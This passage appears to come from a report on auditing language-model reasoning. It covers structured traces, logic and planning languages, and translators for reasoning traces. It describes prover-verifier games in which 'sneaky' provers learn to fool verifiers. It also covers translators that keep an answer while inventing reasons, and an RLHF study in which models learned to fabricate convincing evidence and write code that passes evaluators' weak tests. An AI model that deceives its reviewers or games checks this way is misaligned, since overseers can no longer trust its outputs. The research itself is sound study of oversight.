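Cohen and Cohen examined every trace with a wrong answer in a sample of 690, drawn equally from the BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Of 81 such traces, 63 had a local error and 18 had only a non-local one. They describe non-local errors as "hard to detect, even by careful manual annotators". Fifteen of the 18 came from three tasks. Across all the tasks, non-local errors were more common where the sequence of steps varied more from question to question (a correlation of 0.51), but had almost no relationship with the number of steps (0.04). The results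 suggest that auditors should be more wary of an unfamiliar procedure than of a long one. The format also makes one kind of non-local error easy to check for, since a short script could compare each step's inputs with the earlier outputs, which prose seldom labels.

A step's listed inputs may not include everything the model used. Cohen and Cohen removed the first input from `consistent_sports`, leaving it with only one sport to compare. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model could still read the missing sport earlier in the trace. When they ran the step separately with only its stated input, its result matched the original just 56.8 percent of the time. An auditor can rerun a step this way to test whether it depends only on its listed inputs. Of 25 steps from the language tasks, only three changed the later reasoning significantly when run separately, and the cause was unclear for one of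 them.

The strong model used for the main tests was about as accurate on average with this format as with prose. Only the two authors read the traces to look for errors. In the closest test with people, Zhou and colleagues tried a pseudocode interface on students.

Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a small model to write traces of this kind and then checked them automatically. One task was to calculate medical scores from patient notes using a list of rules. A simple audit counted whether the trace contained one evaluation step for each rule. Fourteen percent of traces failed the audit, and 21 percent of those had the right answer, compared with 47 percent of those that passed. Failing was a useful warning, but passing was weak evidence that the answer was right, since these figures imply that the audit flagged only about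 a fifth of the wrong answers, along with roughly 7 percent of the right ones.

A count like this could have caught the error about record 17. If the model had been required to write one step for each condition in the hospital's rule, the missing step for the seal would have been obvious. But the count would not catch a trace that evaluated the seal and then applied it only to court orders.

Leng and colleagues also tried flagging traces with an unusual sequence of steps, without writing any rules for the task. On the same medical task, the most typical third of their model's traces were right 57 percent of the time and the least typical third 32 percent. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, the least typical third was more accurate than the most typical third by 10 to 14 percentage points, depending on the statistical method. That difference was not statistically significant, but it provides no evidence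 that this kind of audit would have worked for that model on this task. No human auditors took part in the study.

### Copper and probabilistic programs

*CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs*, by Richardson, Feng and colleagues, uses Copper, a small Python-like language from 2026, to turn a finished trace into a probabilistic program, one in which some values are random. Each step becomes a weighted coin flip, which gives a measure of its uncertainty, and `if` statements record which steps depend on which others.

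In their example, the question is whether the members of The Police could perform lawful arrests. The steps in the trace are that the members were musicians, that only law enforcement officers perform lawful arrests, and that the answer is therefore no. The model assigns these steps likelihoods of 0.86, 0.96 and 0.53. The program returns "no" only if all three flips succeed, which has a probability of 0.86 × 0.96 × 0.53, or about 0.44. Otherwise it reports a failure.

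An auditor can then query the program. Assuming that the second step is true raises the probability of "no" to about 0.46. Replacing the likelihoods with the confidence that the model stated for each step (0.7, 0.9 and 0.8) gives 0.50. The program can also calculate how much a small change in each step's probability would affect the result. Here the last step has the most influence, so an auditor with little time might start there.

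These queries are only as reliable as their input numbers, which all come from the model. The likelihood of a step measures how readily the model would write those words, so a common misconception could score highly. Ranking steps by influence also adds little for a simple chain. If *P* is the product of the step probabilities, its sensitivity to a step with probability *p* is *P*/*p*, so the most influential step is always the least likely one. The ranking could be more useful to an auditor when a trace has several branches.

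Richardson and colleagues also point out that multiplying likelihoods penalises longer reasoning. They asked a model whether a sea kayak would fit into a normal car and got an argument for each answer. The three steps for "no" had likelihoods of 0.839, 0.99 and 0.951, and the two for "yes" had 0.921 and 0.92. The steps for "no" were slightly more likely on average, but their product is 0.79, compared with 0.85 for "yes". A model that spells out every step for the auditor would therefore tend to score lower than one that skips some. Copper allows other ways of combining the likelihoods, such as averaging them. Richardson and colleagues describe their case studies as ongoing and report no test with human auditors.

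*Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) applies a similar idea to the code a model writes. It treats the integers and arithmetic operators in the code as random choices, in order to generate alternative programs with fewer calls to the model. The probabilities of those choices might also help an auditor of the bakery program, if they showed that the model had nearly written a plus sign before `loaves_returned`.

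## The case for logic programs and planning languages

To check a Python program, the auditor has to follow its procedure and see whether it answers the question. With a logic program or a planning language, the model writes down only the facts and rules of the problem, and the auditor reads those instead of the solver's derivation. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, argue that this suits some logic problems better than Python. Solving them can mean testing hypotheses, splitting into cases and eliminating options, which are awkward to write as a sequence of commands.

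Auditors save the most reading when a few rules support a long derivation. The same rules can support a conclusion one step from the facts or five steps away, whereas a prose trace gets longer with every step. Accuracy can also improve most on long derivations. On ProofWriter, a set of synthetic logic questions, Pan and colleagues' system beat step-by-step prose by 7 percent on questions that needed no inference and by 39 percent on questions that needed five steps.

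Supporters also argue that an auditor can judge each rule separately. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013, first published in 1986) gives the example "if A and B are parallel lines, then A and B do not intersect". Adding or deleting other rules can't make that rule false. An auditor with thirty such rules can check them one at a time, in any order, or share them among colleagues.

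### Facts, rules and queries

Prolog, which dates from 1972, is the best-known logic programming language. It uses `\+` where answer-set programming uses `not`. A correct Prolog program for the hospital's rule could look like this.

```
authorised(R) :- consent(R).
authorised(R) :- court_order(R).
release(R)    :- authorised(R), \+ sealed(R).

consent(r17).  sealed(r17).
court_order(r18).
```

The lines with `:-` are rules, the others are facts, and the capital `R` stands for any record. A user types a query such as `?- release(r18).` *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) explains that Prolog works backwards from the query. It normally tries rules from top to bottom and conditions from left to right, and returns to the most recent choice when a condition fails.

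For record 18, Prolog finds the `release` rule, which has two conditions. It finds no consent, so it goes back and meets the first condition with the court order. It then fails to derive `sealed(r18)`, so the second condition holds and the result is `true`. For record 17, it finds the consent but also the seal. It goes back to look for a court order, finds none and returns `false`.

Answer-set programming needs no query, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. The solver returns answer sets. *A primer on Answer Set Programming* describes each one as "a possible view of the world" compatible with the rules. For the program above, with `not` in place of `\+`, the only answer set contains the three facts, `authorised` for both records, and `release(r18)`.

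*Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) gives the exact test for a candidate set *S*. The test replaces the variables with the actual records, then deletes every rule that has a condition `not a` where `a` is in *S*. It then deletes the `not` conditions from the other rules. *S* is an answer set if it is a minimal set of statements that satisfies the remaining rules. Here `sealed(r17)` is in *S*, so the test deletes the release rule for record 17. The release rule for record 18 loses its `not` condition, and the remaining rules produce exactly *S*.

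First-order logic looks similar but treats missing information differently. In the notation of Prover9, a program that searches for proofs, the release rule would be:

```
all x ((Consent(x) | CourtOrder(x)) & -Sealed(x) -> Release(x)).
```

The condition `-Sealed(x)` holds only if the prover can prove that the record is not sealed. Nobody has stated that about record 18, so the answer is "uncertain". The answer for record 17 is also "uncertain", because the formula covers only when the hospital may release a record, not when it must refuse. A second formula, `all x (Sealed(x) -> -Release(x))`, would settle that case.

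A first-order prover can also infer that a rule's condition is false when its conclusion is false. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, Karen binge-watches every popular Netflix show and downloads a show if and only if she binge-watches it. She has not downloaded *Black Mirror*, so the prover derives that it isn't popular. A Prolog program with the same rules would also return `false` when queried about whether the show is popular, but only because it can't derive that it is. An auditor who saw only the two answers couldn't tell which one was based on a proof that the show isn't popular.

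### From an English question to a solver's answer

Pan and colleagues' system, Logic-LM, has three stages. First, a language model translates the question into one of four formal notations, chosen to suit the type of problem. A solver then works out the result. Finally, an interpreter, which may be a few fixed rules or another language model, turns the result into an answer to the question. If the solver reports an error, the model can use the message to revise its formulas.

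The sample prompts put an English sentence beside each formula, as in `minivan > convertible ::: The minivan is newer than the convertible.` This helps an auditor compare the two, but the solver doesn't use the English. One published prompt declares a predicate `Quiet` but then contains the line `Quite(Anne, True) ::: Anne is quiet.` A solver would treat `Quite` and `Quiet` as unrelated, so no rule about quiet people would apply to Anne. An auditor who reads the English and only glances at the formula will probably miss the difference.

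Another error came from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on a question about five golfers. Dan finished second and above Eve, which the model wrote as `Dan > Eve`. Another line defines 1 as first place and 5 as last, so the constraint should be `Dan < Eve`. An auditor who doesn't check that line could miss the error. The correct constraint puts Eve third, but the faulty one puts her first.

Solver messages can help a model fix the syntax of its formulas, but they don't help with errors of meaning like these. When GPT-4 used them to revise its formulas for FOLIO, a set of logic questions written by experts, the share that the solver could run rose from 79.9 to 85.8 percent. The accuracy of the formulas that ran barely changed, going from 80.4 to 79.9 percent.

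*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses first-order logic for every problem. A model translates the same question ten times, Prover9 runs on each translation, and the most common answer is chosen. Voting makes the auditor's task less clear, because translations that lead to the same answer can contain different formulas, and an auditor who approves one translation has not checked the others.

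Two of LINC's typical failures come from formulas that don't give the prover a fact it needs. In one question, anyone who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read *Walden*. The model's formulas left out that Harry is a person, so Prover9 couldn't conclude that he gained knowledge. In another, the model combined three facts in a single predicate, `NaziGermanPolitician`, so the prover couldn't derive that the man was German. LINC answered "uncertain" both times. In general, it identified fewer of the true and false statements than prose reasoning did, but its definite answers were more often correct. An auditor could therefore start by checking the "uncertain" answers for missing premises.

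GPT-4's prose reasoning had different errors. In one trace, it found no evidence that platypuses are reptiles and then labeled the statement false instead of uncertain. In another, it inferred A from "if A then B" and B. A sound prover does neither, so an auditor of formal logic doesn't have to look for these errors. LINC with GPT-4 answered 98.3 percent of the ProofWriter questions correctly, 26 points more than prose reasoning. On FOLIO, it scored 72.5 percent and prose reasoning scored 75.3 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

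### Two ways to misread a missing fact

The word `not` is probably the likeliest part of a logic program to mislead someone who reads it as English.

```
may_give_penicillin(P) :- patient(P), not allergic(P).
patient(ada).
allergic(ben).
```

The solver concludes that Ada may have penicillin, although nobody has asked her about allergies. It uses negation as failure, which Clark described in *Negation as Failure* (1978), and infers "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. Only the third line could prove an allergy, and it concerns Ben. A reader would take the rule to mean that somebody must have established that the patient has no allergy. Clark showed that negation as failure is sound if the reader takes the program as an implicit definition of each predicate, so that the third line means that Ben has an allergy and nobody else does.

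Answer-set programming also has a stronger negation, written with a minus sign. With `-allergic(P)` in the rule, the solver would withhold penicillin until the program contained `-allergic(ada)` or a way to derive it. Most people would read both versions as "not allergic", but if a model leaves out Ada's allergy when copying from the medical notes, `not` permits the drug and the minus sign blocks it. Likewise, if the model had left out the fact `sealed(r17)`, even the correct release rule would have released the hospital record.

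A program without any negation can also surprise its reader.

```
treated_on_ward_3(ada).
treated_on_ward_3(ben).
?- treated_on_ward_3(cy).
```

Prolog returns `false`. If the original question mentioned only that Ada and Ben were on the ward, a person would say there is no way to know about Cy. Prolog's `false` means only that it could not derive the statement. Reading it as "Cy was not treated there" requires the closed-world assumption, that every true fact is either in the program or follows from it.

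The assumption is often reasonable. The lecture notes *Philosophy, Computing, and Artificial Intelligence* use the example of someone who sees no 10:00 flight on a schedule and concludes that there isn't one, which is justified if the schedule lists every flight. Similarly, the slides *Negation* point out that library software can treat a book as available because no loan is on record, although classical logic doesn't permit the inference. The program doesn't show whether the model had a complete list, so the auditor has to check this for each predicate. The list is probably complete if it comes from a loan register, but probably not if it comes from a short description of a patient.

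### Types, actions and goals in PDDL

PDDL splits a planning problem into two files. The domain file contains the object types, the predicates that describe a state of the world, and the actions. The problem file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. This is the main part of a domain for a delivery robot with one gripper.

```
(:types place item)
(:predicates (robot-at ?p - place) (at ?i - item ?p - place)
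             (holding ?i - item) (hand-empty))

(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (robot-at ?from)
  :effect (and (robot-at ?to) (not (robot-at ?from))))

(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?i - item ?p - place)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?p) (at ?i ?p) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?i) (not (at ?i ?p)) (not (hand-empty))))

(:action put-down
  :parameters (?i - item ?p - place)
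  :precondition (and (robot-at ?p) (holding ?i))
  :effect (and (at ?i ?p) (hand-empty) (not (holding ?i))))
```

The types prevent the robot from picking up a place or moving to an item. In an effect, `not` removes a fact from the current state. If `pick-up` lacked `(not (at ?i ?p))`, an item the robot picked up would be both in the gripper and on the shelf.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, give a method for using a language model with such files. A human expert writes the domain file once. The model then receives a request in English, together with one sample request and its problem file, and writes a problem file of its own. A planner finds the plan, and the model translates it back into English. Suppose the request is to fetch insulin and dressings from the pharmacy and bring them to the ward, where the robot is now. The model would write:

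```
(:objects pharmacy ward - place  insulin dressings - item)
(:init (robot-at ward) (hand-empty)
       (at insulin pharmacy) (at dressings pharmacy))
(:goal (and (at insulin ward) (at dressings ward)))
```

The planner starts from the initial state and looks for actions whose preconditions hold. The robot can't pick anything up yet because both items are in the pharmacy, so it can only move. The planner applies that action's effects to get a new state, and repeats the process until it reaches a state that satisfies the goal. Larger problems have too many states to try all of them, so planners estimate which are closest to the goal and explore those first. Here the shortest plan has eight actions because the robot has to make two trips.

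This division of labour helps the auditor, who can check the domain once and then read only a short problem file for each request. Errors in that file also tend to be noticeable. Liu and colleagues report that most of their failures came from faulty problem files, such as one that omitted an initial condition and left the planner with no solution. GPT-4 also needed the sample. Without it, GPT-4 invented a predicate for a block-stacking puzzle and did not state that one block was on the table. With a sample, the method found the best plan for 90 percent of 20 such puzzles, compared with 15 percent when GPT-4 planned in prose.

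The translation back into English has no such safeguard, because no solver checks it. An auditor should read the planner's own output.

### A valid plan that would fail on the ward

A plan validator replays a plan against the domain and problem files. It starts from the initial state, checks each action's preconditions, applies its effects, and then checks whether the goal is met. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (Vyas, Graux and colleagues, 2025) used a validator called VAL to test plans that models had written themselves.

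Now suppose that whoever wrote the `pick-up` action left out `(hand-empty)`. The planner returns this plan.

```
(move ward pharmacy)
(pick-up insulin pharmacy)
(pick-up dressings pharmacy)
(move pharmacy ward)
(put-down insulin ward)
(put-down dressings ward)
```

The validator accepts the plan because every precondition in the file holds at every step and both items end up on the ward. But in the pharmacy, the robot will reach for the dressings while its only gripper still holds the insulin. A planner searching for the shortest plan was bound to return this one, because it has six actions and the workable plan has eight. A missing initial fact often leaves a planner with no plan, but a missing precondition allows more plans, and some may look better because they omit actions the robot needs to take.

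Vyas and colleagues grade model-written PDDL on whether its syntax is valid, whether it works with the planning software, and whether it is equivalent to a correct version. Software can check the first two for a new problem. Checking equivalence requires a correct version to compare against, which an auditor doesn't normally have.

Software can detect some omissions. In *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models* (2024), Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues had GPT-4 write both files and then ran a series of automatic checks. One check flags any fact in the initial state that no action requires. It would have caught the missing `(hand-empty)`, because no other action in the delivery domain has that precondition. It would have missed the PDDL error about record 17, because the precondition there does mention the seal.

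Smirnov and colleagues also reported that some actions never appeared in the plan, because GPT-4 tended to leave out dependencies between actions, which allowed the planner to skip them. In a pizza-making domain, plans used only 48 percent of the actions the model had defined. The researchers still expect a person to make the final check. In the cases they sampled, correcting the generated files took minutes, and they estimate that writing them from scratch would take hours.

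### Reading the plan or reading the domain

The six-line plan is the easiest text in this example to read. Someone who has never seen PDDL can work out what `(pick-up insulin pharmacy)` means, and anyone who knows the robot will be suspicious of two pick-ups in a row. To find the same error in the domain file, the auditor has to notice that a condition is missing from a list that looks complete.

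Longer plans are harder to check because the auditor has to track how each action changes the world. Liu and colleagues print a prose plan by GPT-4 for rearranging five blocks, where no block may have more than one other block on it. Step 2 puts block 3 on block 5. Step 4 puts block 2 on block 5 as well, which the rule forbids, but step 4 looks fine to a reader who has forgotten step 2. A validator would reject the plan at that step. People and validators therefore catch different errors, since a validator can track the state through hundreds of actions but can't detect a mistake about how many grippers the robot has.

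A sensible plan is weak evidence that the domain is right. If the request had been for insulin alone, the faulty domain would still have produced a good plan. An auditor who reads only plans won't find the missing precondition until a request exposes it. Adding the precondition to the domain prevents the same error in every later plan.

### Rules that interact

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), who want machines to be able to explain ethical decisions, write in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* that "logic rules are easily comprehensible by humans", and call this one of the most recognised advantages of logic-based representations. This is plausible for a single rule with well-chosen names, though experiments on readers are a better test than the look of the notation. Ethical rules usually allow exceptions, which `not` can express in a few characters. *Automating Defeasible Reasoning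 in Law* (2022) applies answer-set programming to legal rules.

Whole programs are different. Suppose the hospital adds a rule that minors' records count as sealed, and record 18 belongs to a minor.

```
sealed(R) :- minor(R).
minor(r18).
```

Both lines are correct and the release rule has not changed, but the solver no longer derives `release(r18)`. *Default reasoning over domains and concept hierarchies* describes answer-set programming as non-monotonic, meaning that adding facts and rules doesn't necessarily yield more conclusions. Heckerman and Horvitz's reason for judging rules separately doesn't apply here, because they had in mind strict deductive rules, whose conclusions still hold whatever is added later. To know which records the release rule covers, an auditor has to find every other rule that could derive a seal.

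Their own criticism was of rules that include a number for how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. A burglar alarm is evidence of a burglary, but it is much weaker evidence once the radio has reported an earthquake, because an earthquake can also set off the alarm. No single number for "if the alarm sounds, there is a burglary" is right in both situations.

Rules can also depend on each other in a circle.

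```
patient(kim).
ward_a(P) :- patient(P), not ward_b(P).
ward_b(P) :- patient(P), not ward_a(P).
```

Each rule on its own looks like a default, such as "put the patient on ward A unless the patient is on ward B". Together, the rules leave the choice open, so the program has one answer set with Kim on ward A and another with Kim on ward B. *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019) gives the same pattern in its simplest form. Prolog would loop indefinitely if asked where Kim is. Dyoub and colleagues note that a program means the same in Prolog and answer set programming only if it has no such circular rules and no constraints.

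Formulas can also interact through the names they use. In a question about wild turkeys, GPT-4 wrote `WildTurkey(eastern)` in one formula and `EasternWildTurkey(x)` in another. Pan and colleagues point out that the first was valid in isolation but did not fit with the formulas that followed. An auditor checking each formula separately would have approved both.

The auditor can have the solver look for a bad combination. These lines test the faulty rules about releasing records.

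```
release(R) :- consent(R).
release(R) :- court_order(R), not sealed(R).

{consent(r); court_order(r); sealed(r)}.
:- not release(r).
:- not sealed(r).
```

The braces let the solver include any combination of the three facts. A rule with nothing to the left of `:-` is a constraint, which rules out every answer set that meets its condition. The two remaining answer sets, in which the hospital releases a sealed record, are the cases that the Python test of `may_release` printed. The corrected program has no answer sets. Here the auditor only has to describe the forbidden result, and the solver finds the cases that produce it.

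### Tasks that suit each language

Prolog fits questions about policies, eligibility and contracts when the facts come from a complete register. Answer-set programming fits the same questions and is better when several solutions are acceptable. *Making LLMs Reason?* (Beiser and Penz, 2025) describes answer-set programming as a common choice for complex planning and scheduling. First-order logic is safer when the facts come from a short text that leaves things out, because the right answer is then often "uncertain". It can also express statements that a plain logic program handles badly, such as "a Czech person wrote a book in 1946", which doesn't identify the person.

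PDDL is useful when the answer is a sequence of actions and somebody can list what each action requires and changes, as in deliveries, warehouse work or a clinical procedure with fixed steps. It adds little when nothing happens in sequence. The PDDL version of the question about record 17 had one action and a one-step plan, and the planner only evaluated the condition that the Python function evaluated in one line.

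Python is the more natural choice for a question that is mostly arithmetic. None of these languages helps with a judgement such as what a patient "would reasonably expect".

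## The case for translating free reasoning into a readable version

When a model reasons in Python or PDDL, the same text has to work for both the model and the auditor. Supporters of translation would use a separate text for each. The model first reasons in whatever way gets the best answers, including abbreviations, false starts and mixed languages. A second step then rewrites this reasoning for the auditor as prose, a program or a set of logical rules.

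### Traces that help models and traces that help readers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati compared the two needs in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* They trained four small Llama and Qwen models on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces for questions about events that happened at the same time, using only the traces that reached the right answer. For comparison, they trained the same models on short summaries of those traces, on explanations written after the fact, and on correct traces that a conventional program assembled from the relevant facts.

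The original R1 traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. Yet the 100 people who rated the traces, 25 for each kind, found R1's the least interpretable. They rated how well they understood the reasoning at 3.46 out of 5 for R1's traces and 4.55 for the summaries. They rated the mental demand of reading them at 4.65 for R1's traces and 2.87 for the summaries. The program's traces had the best interpretability ratings but improved the models' accuracy the least. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces only to improve the model and should write explanations for users separately.

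These are ratings from people who did not have to find an error. The accuracy figures are for the small models trained on the traces, and R1 itself might have lost little accuracy by reasoning more readably.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a more general argument for separation. They define a model's language drift as the average distance between what the model writes and what people would write in response to the same prompts. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. They prove that training a model on fixed examples limits how far it can drift, but rewarding it only for correct final answers does not. They also prove that for any cap on drift, some looser cap would allow a higher expected reward.

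The second proof gives weaker support for separation than it seems, because the distance covers the answer as well as the trace. A model that reasoned in perfect English but became surer of the right answer than people are would count as drifting. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this, and argue that in that case the words of the trace have changed meaning. They don't establish how much a given cap would reduce the reward in practice.

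Some users already translate what models write. Sullivan and Koller describe "Claudish-to-English" tools, which rewrite the clipped prose of Anthropic's Claude models in plain English. One turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge". They also found that the same model drifted in different ways when they trained it twice on the same data, so a translator built for one model may not work for another.

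### How a prover-verifier game works

The best-known way to train for checkable solutions is the prover-verifier game, which Kirchner and colleagues adapted to language models from a 2021 proposal by Anil and colleagues. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover is instructed to play one of two roles. In both, it tries to write solutions that the verifier accepts, but it aims for correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role.

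The verifier scores each solution from 0 to 1. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solution to every problem is correct and scores 1. Soundness means that every incorrect solution from any prover of the same kind scores 0.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover gives its best response, idealised players reach an equilibrium exactly when both properties hold. Real models only approximate these idealised players.

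Training runs in rounds. In each round, the verifier first learns from half of the problems to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its example solutions come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. The prover then trains on the other half by reinforcement learning against the new verifier. Both models start each round from their original state, so only the example solutions carry over.

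The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem. Let *V*′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch. The following reward worked best.

| Role | Solution | Reward if *V*′ is above zero | Reward otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Correct | *V*′ | −1 |
| Helpful | Incorrect | −*V*′ | −1 |
| Sneaky | Incorrect | *V*′ | −1 |
| Sneaky | Correct | −*V*′ | −1 |

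As the last column shows, the helpful prover gets −1 even for a correct solution if the verifier rates it less convincing than average, so its solutions have to be both correct and easy to check.

Sneaky solutions that fool the verifier in one round become training examples in the next, so the verifier gets harder to fool and the prover has to find new tricks. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example with a word problem. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. After one round, the sneaky prover's solution included the false calculation 5 × 9 = 36. After three rounds, its solution multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. A Python interpreter would have prevented the first error but not the second, which is a misreading of the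 question.

The verifier has to be weaker than the prover, but not by too much. Training worked with a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to read.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness ahead of convincingness. The sneaky and helpful provers soon wrote in recognisably different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the styles instead of checking the solutions.

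### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether solutions that a small model could check were easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, with 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgements. Nobody told the contractors whether they had judged correctly. Over the rounds of the game, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately.

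The model trained only to give correct answers began to solve each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when checking these highly optimised solutions as when checking less optimised ones.

The prover-verifier game achieved only half the accuracy gain from training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of 60 percent with the game and 80 percent with correctness training, a legibility tax of 20 percentage points.

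There is weaker evidence that people also find sneaky solutions from later rounds harder to catch. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who judged the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

They also suspect that their measure overstates the tax, because the model had to solve the problem and justify the answer in the same text. They propose training a second model to turn the first model's rough working into a well-written proof. This would also avoid training the original reasoning directly, since that might teach a model to hide its intentions.

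### A translator that keeps the answer

Kim and Lee built this second model, a translator. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then left it unchanged. Given the problem and the solver's solution, the translator rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it. It has to keep the solver's answer even if that answer is wrong. Kim and Lee call such a translation "faithful", but they compare only the final answers, so "answer-preserving" is more exact.

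The game also has a sneaky translator, which writes convincing solutions with wrong answers. It receives the correct answer so that it can avoid giving it. Completeness still requires the verifier to accept every correct solution that the translator writes, but no longer requires the translator to be correct every time, since it can't correct the solver.

The solver correctly answered 57.0 percent of 1,024 school mathematics problems on its own and 56.9 percent with the translator. A model trained with the ordinary game answered only 22.3 percent correctly. Translation barely changed the solver's accuracy because it kept the solver's answer in 99.8 percent of cases. This shows that a translator can learn to rewrite an argument without changing its conclusion.

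The gap between 56.9 and 22.3 percent probably overstates the benefit of separation. The model in the ordinary game had to write its proof without working anything out beforehand, and Kim and Lee say this could be another main cause of its low score. The models were also small and old. The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7b (2023), and the verifier was Qwen2-1.5B (2024).

Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and more structured during training. This is at best weak evidence that people would find them easier to check, and nobody tested whether people could check them.

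If a solver is right 57 percent of the time, the translator has to argue for a wrong answer the other 43 percent. An auditor would want the translation to make the solver's mistake as obvious as possible, but in the theoretical version of the game, the translator gains by making the wrong answer convincing. The reward that Kim and Lee used weakens this incentive. When the solver is wrong, a translation that scores above its group's average loses more the further above average it is, but one that scores below average loses even more. The translator therefore still does better by being slightly convincing than by being unconvincing.

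### Keeping the answer and inventing the reasons

Suppose a solver correctly concludes that the hospital may not release record 17, because it is sealed. A translator might write this:

> The hospital may not release record 17, because no court has ordered its release.

The answer hasn't changed, so the translation would pass Kim and Lee's test of faithfulness. But the reason it gives is wrong, because the patient's consent would have been enough if the record had not been sealed. A hospital that relied on this explanation would wrongly refuse to release other records.

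An instruction to keep the answer doesn't prevent this. *CoTranslator* (2026) rewrites a model's solutions as more natural reasoning for training other models, and its prompt requires the translator to preserve the conclusion and the answer format. A separate rubric lists signs that a trace started from a known answer, such as an unsupported jump or a search guided by that answer, and requires the grader to quote the exact words that show this. An auditor could check translations against a similar list.

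Fluent explanations can also be unrelated to what they are supposed to explain. In one experiment in *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), a model had to explain computer code. Its internal representations scored 98.6 percent on a measure of how well training had coupled them to the output of a code-checking program, but its explanations described unrelated algorithms.

Supporters of translation can reply that an auditor who only wants to know whether an answer is right does not need the model's original reasons. This argument is strongest when the question contains everything the auditor needs, as in a school mathematics problem. An auditor would also catch the invented reason about record 17 by comparing it with the hospital's rule.

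Another possible safeguard is to translate the reasoning into a program instead of prose. A prose translation can end with the solver's answer whether or not the argument supports it, whereas an interpreter has to calculate the answer from the program. If the program's answer differs from the solver's, the auditor knows something is wrong. A translator could still make them agree by changing a fact, such as by setting `sealed=False`, so the auditor would have to compare the program's inputs with the question.

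An auditor can also test a translation by changing the question. The method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) rewrites a model's reasoning so that a reader can predict how the model would answer a different question. With record 17, the auditor could ask what the model would conclude if the record were not sealed. Under the invented explanation, the hospital still could not release it, because there would still be no court order. If the model now permits the release, the explanation has failed the test. The auditor would need a question that the translator had not seen, because the paper's rewriting prompt includes the model's answer to the changed question.

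### Training for approval

A translator might also learn to persuade auditors instead of helping them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people would approve of. In one task, models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, models wrote Python programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

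The training made the models' answers hardly any more accurate, but it led people to approve more of them, including many more of the wrong ones.

| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

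In the first reading experiment, the detection rate fell from 59 to 35 percent after the model was trained. Lack of effort doesn't explain the drop, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

Both the original and the trained model made up evidence, but the trained model's fabrications were more convincing. One fabrication included precise economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained model's arguments were also more consistent, while the original model sometimes defended one answer and then switched to the other.

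In programming, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because students in a pilot had mostly written a few simple tests. The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Students who could not follow a program relied on testing it, and some wrong programs passed every test they wrote. One of these passed only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's own tests, while a more readable program from the original model passed 58.3 percent and was easier to reject. So even though code is exact and can be run, an auditor can still accept a wrong program if the model has learned to pass the auditor's tests.

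Two years later, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) disputed how much of this would happen in normal training. They found that the original study's code cut the reading passages short. In about 86 to 88 percent of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, was given none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it. The code also cut off about a third of the programming prompts and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs.

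Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment based on general preferences, but they used full passages and a newer model, and made other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, and they accept that training for approval can create an incentive to mislead. Given their criticism, the numbers in the table are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a well-designed system.

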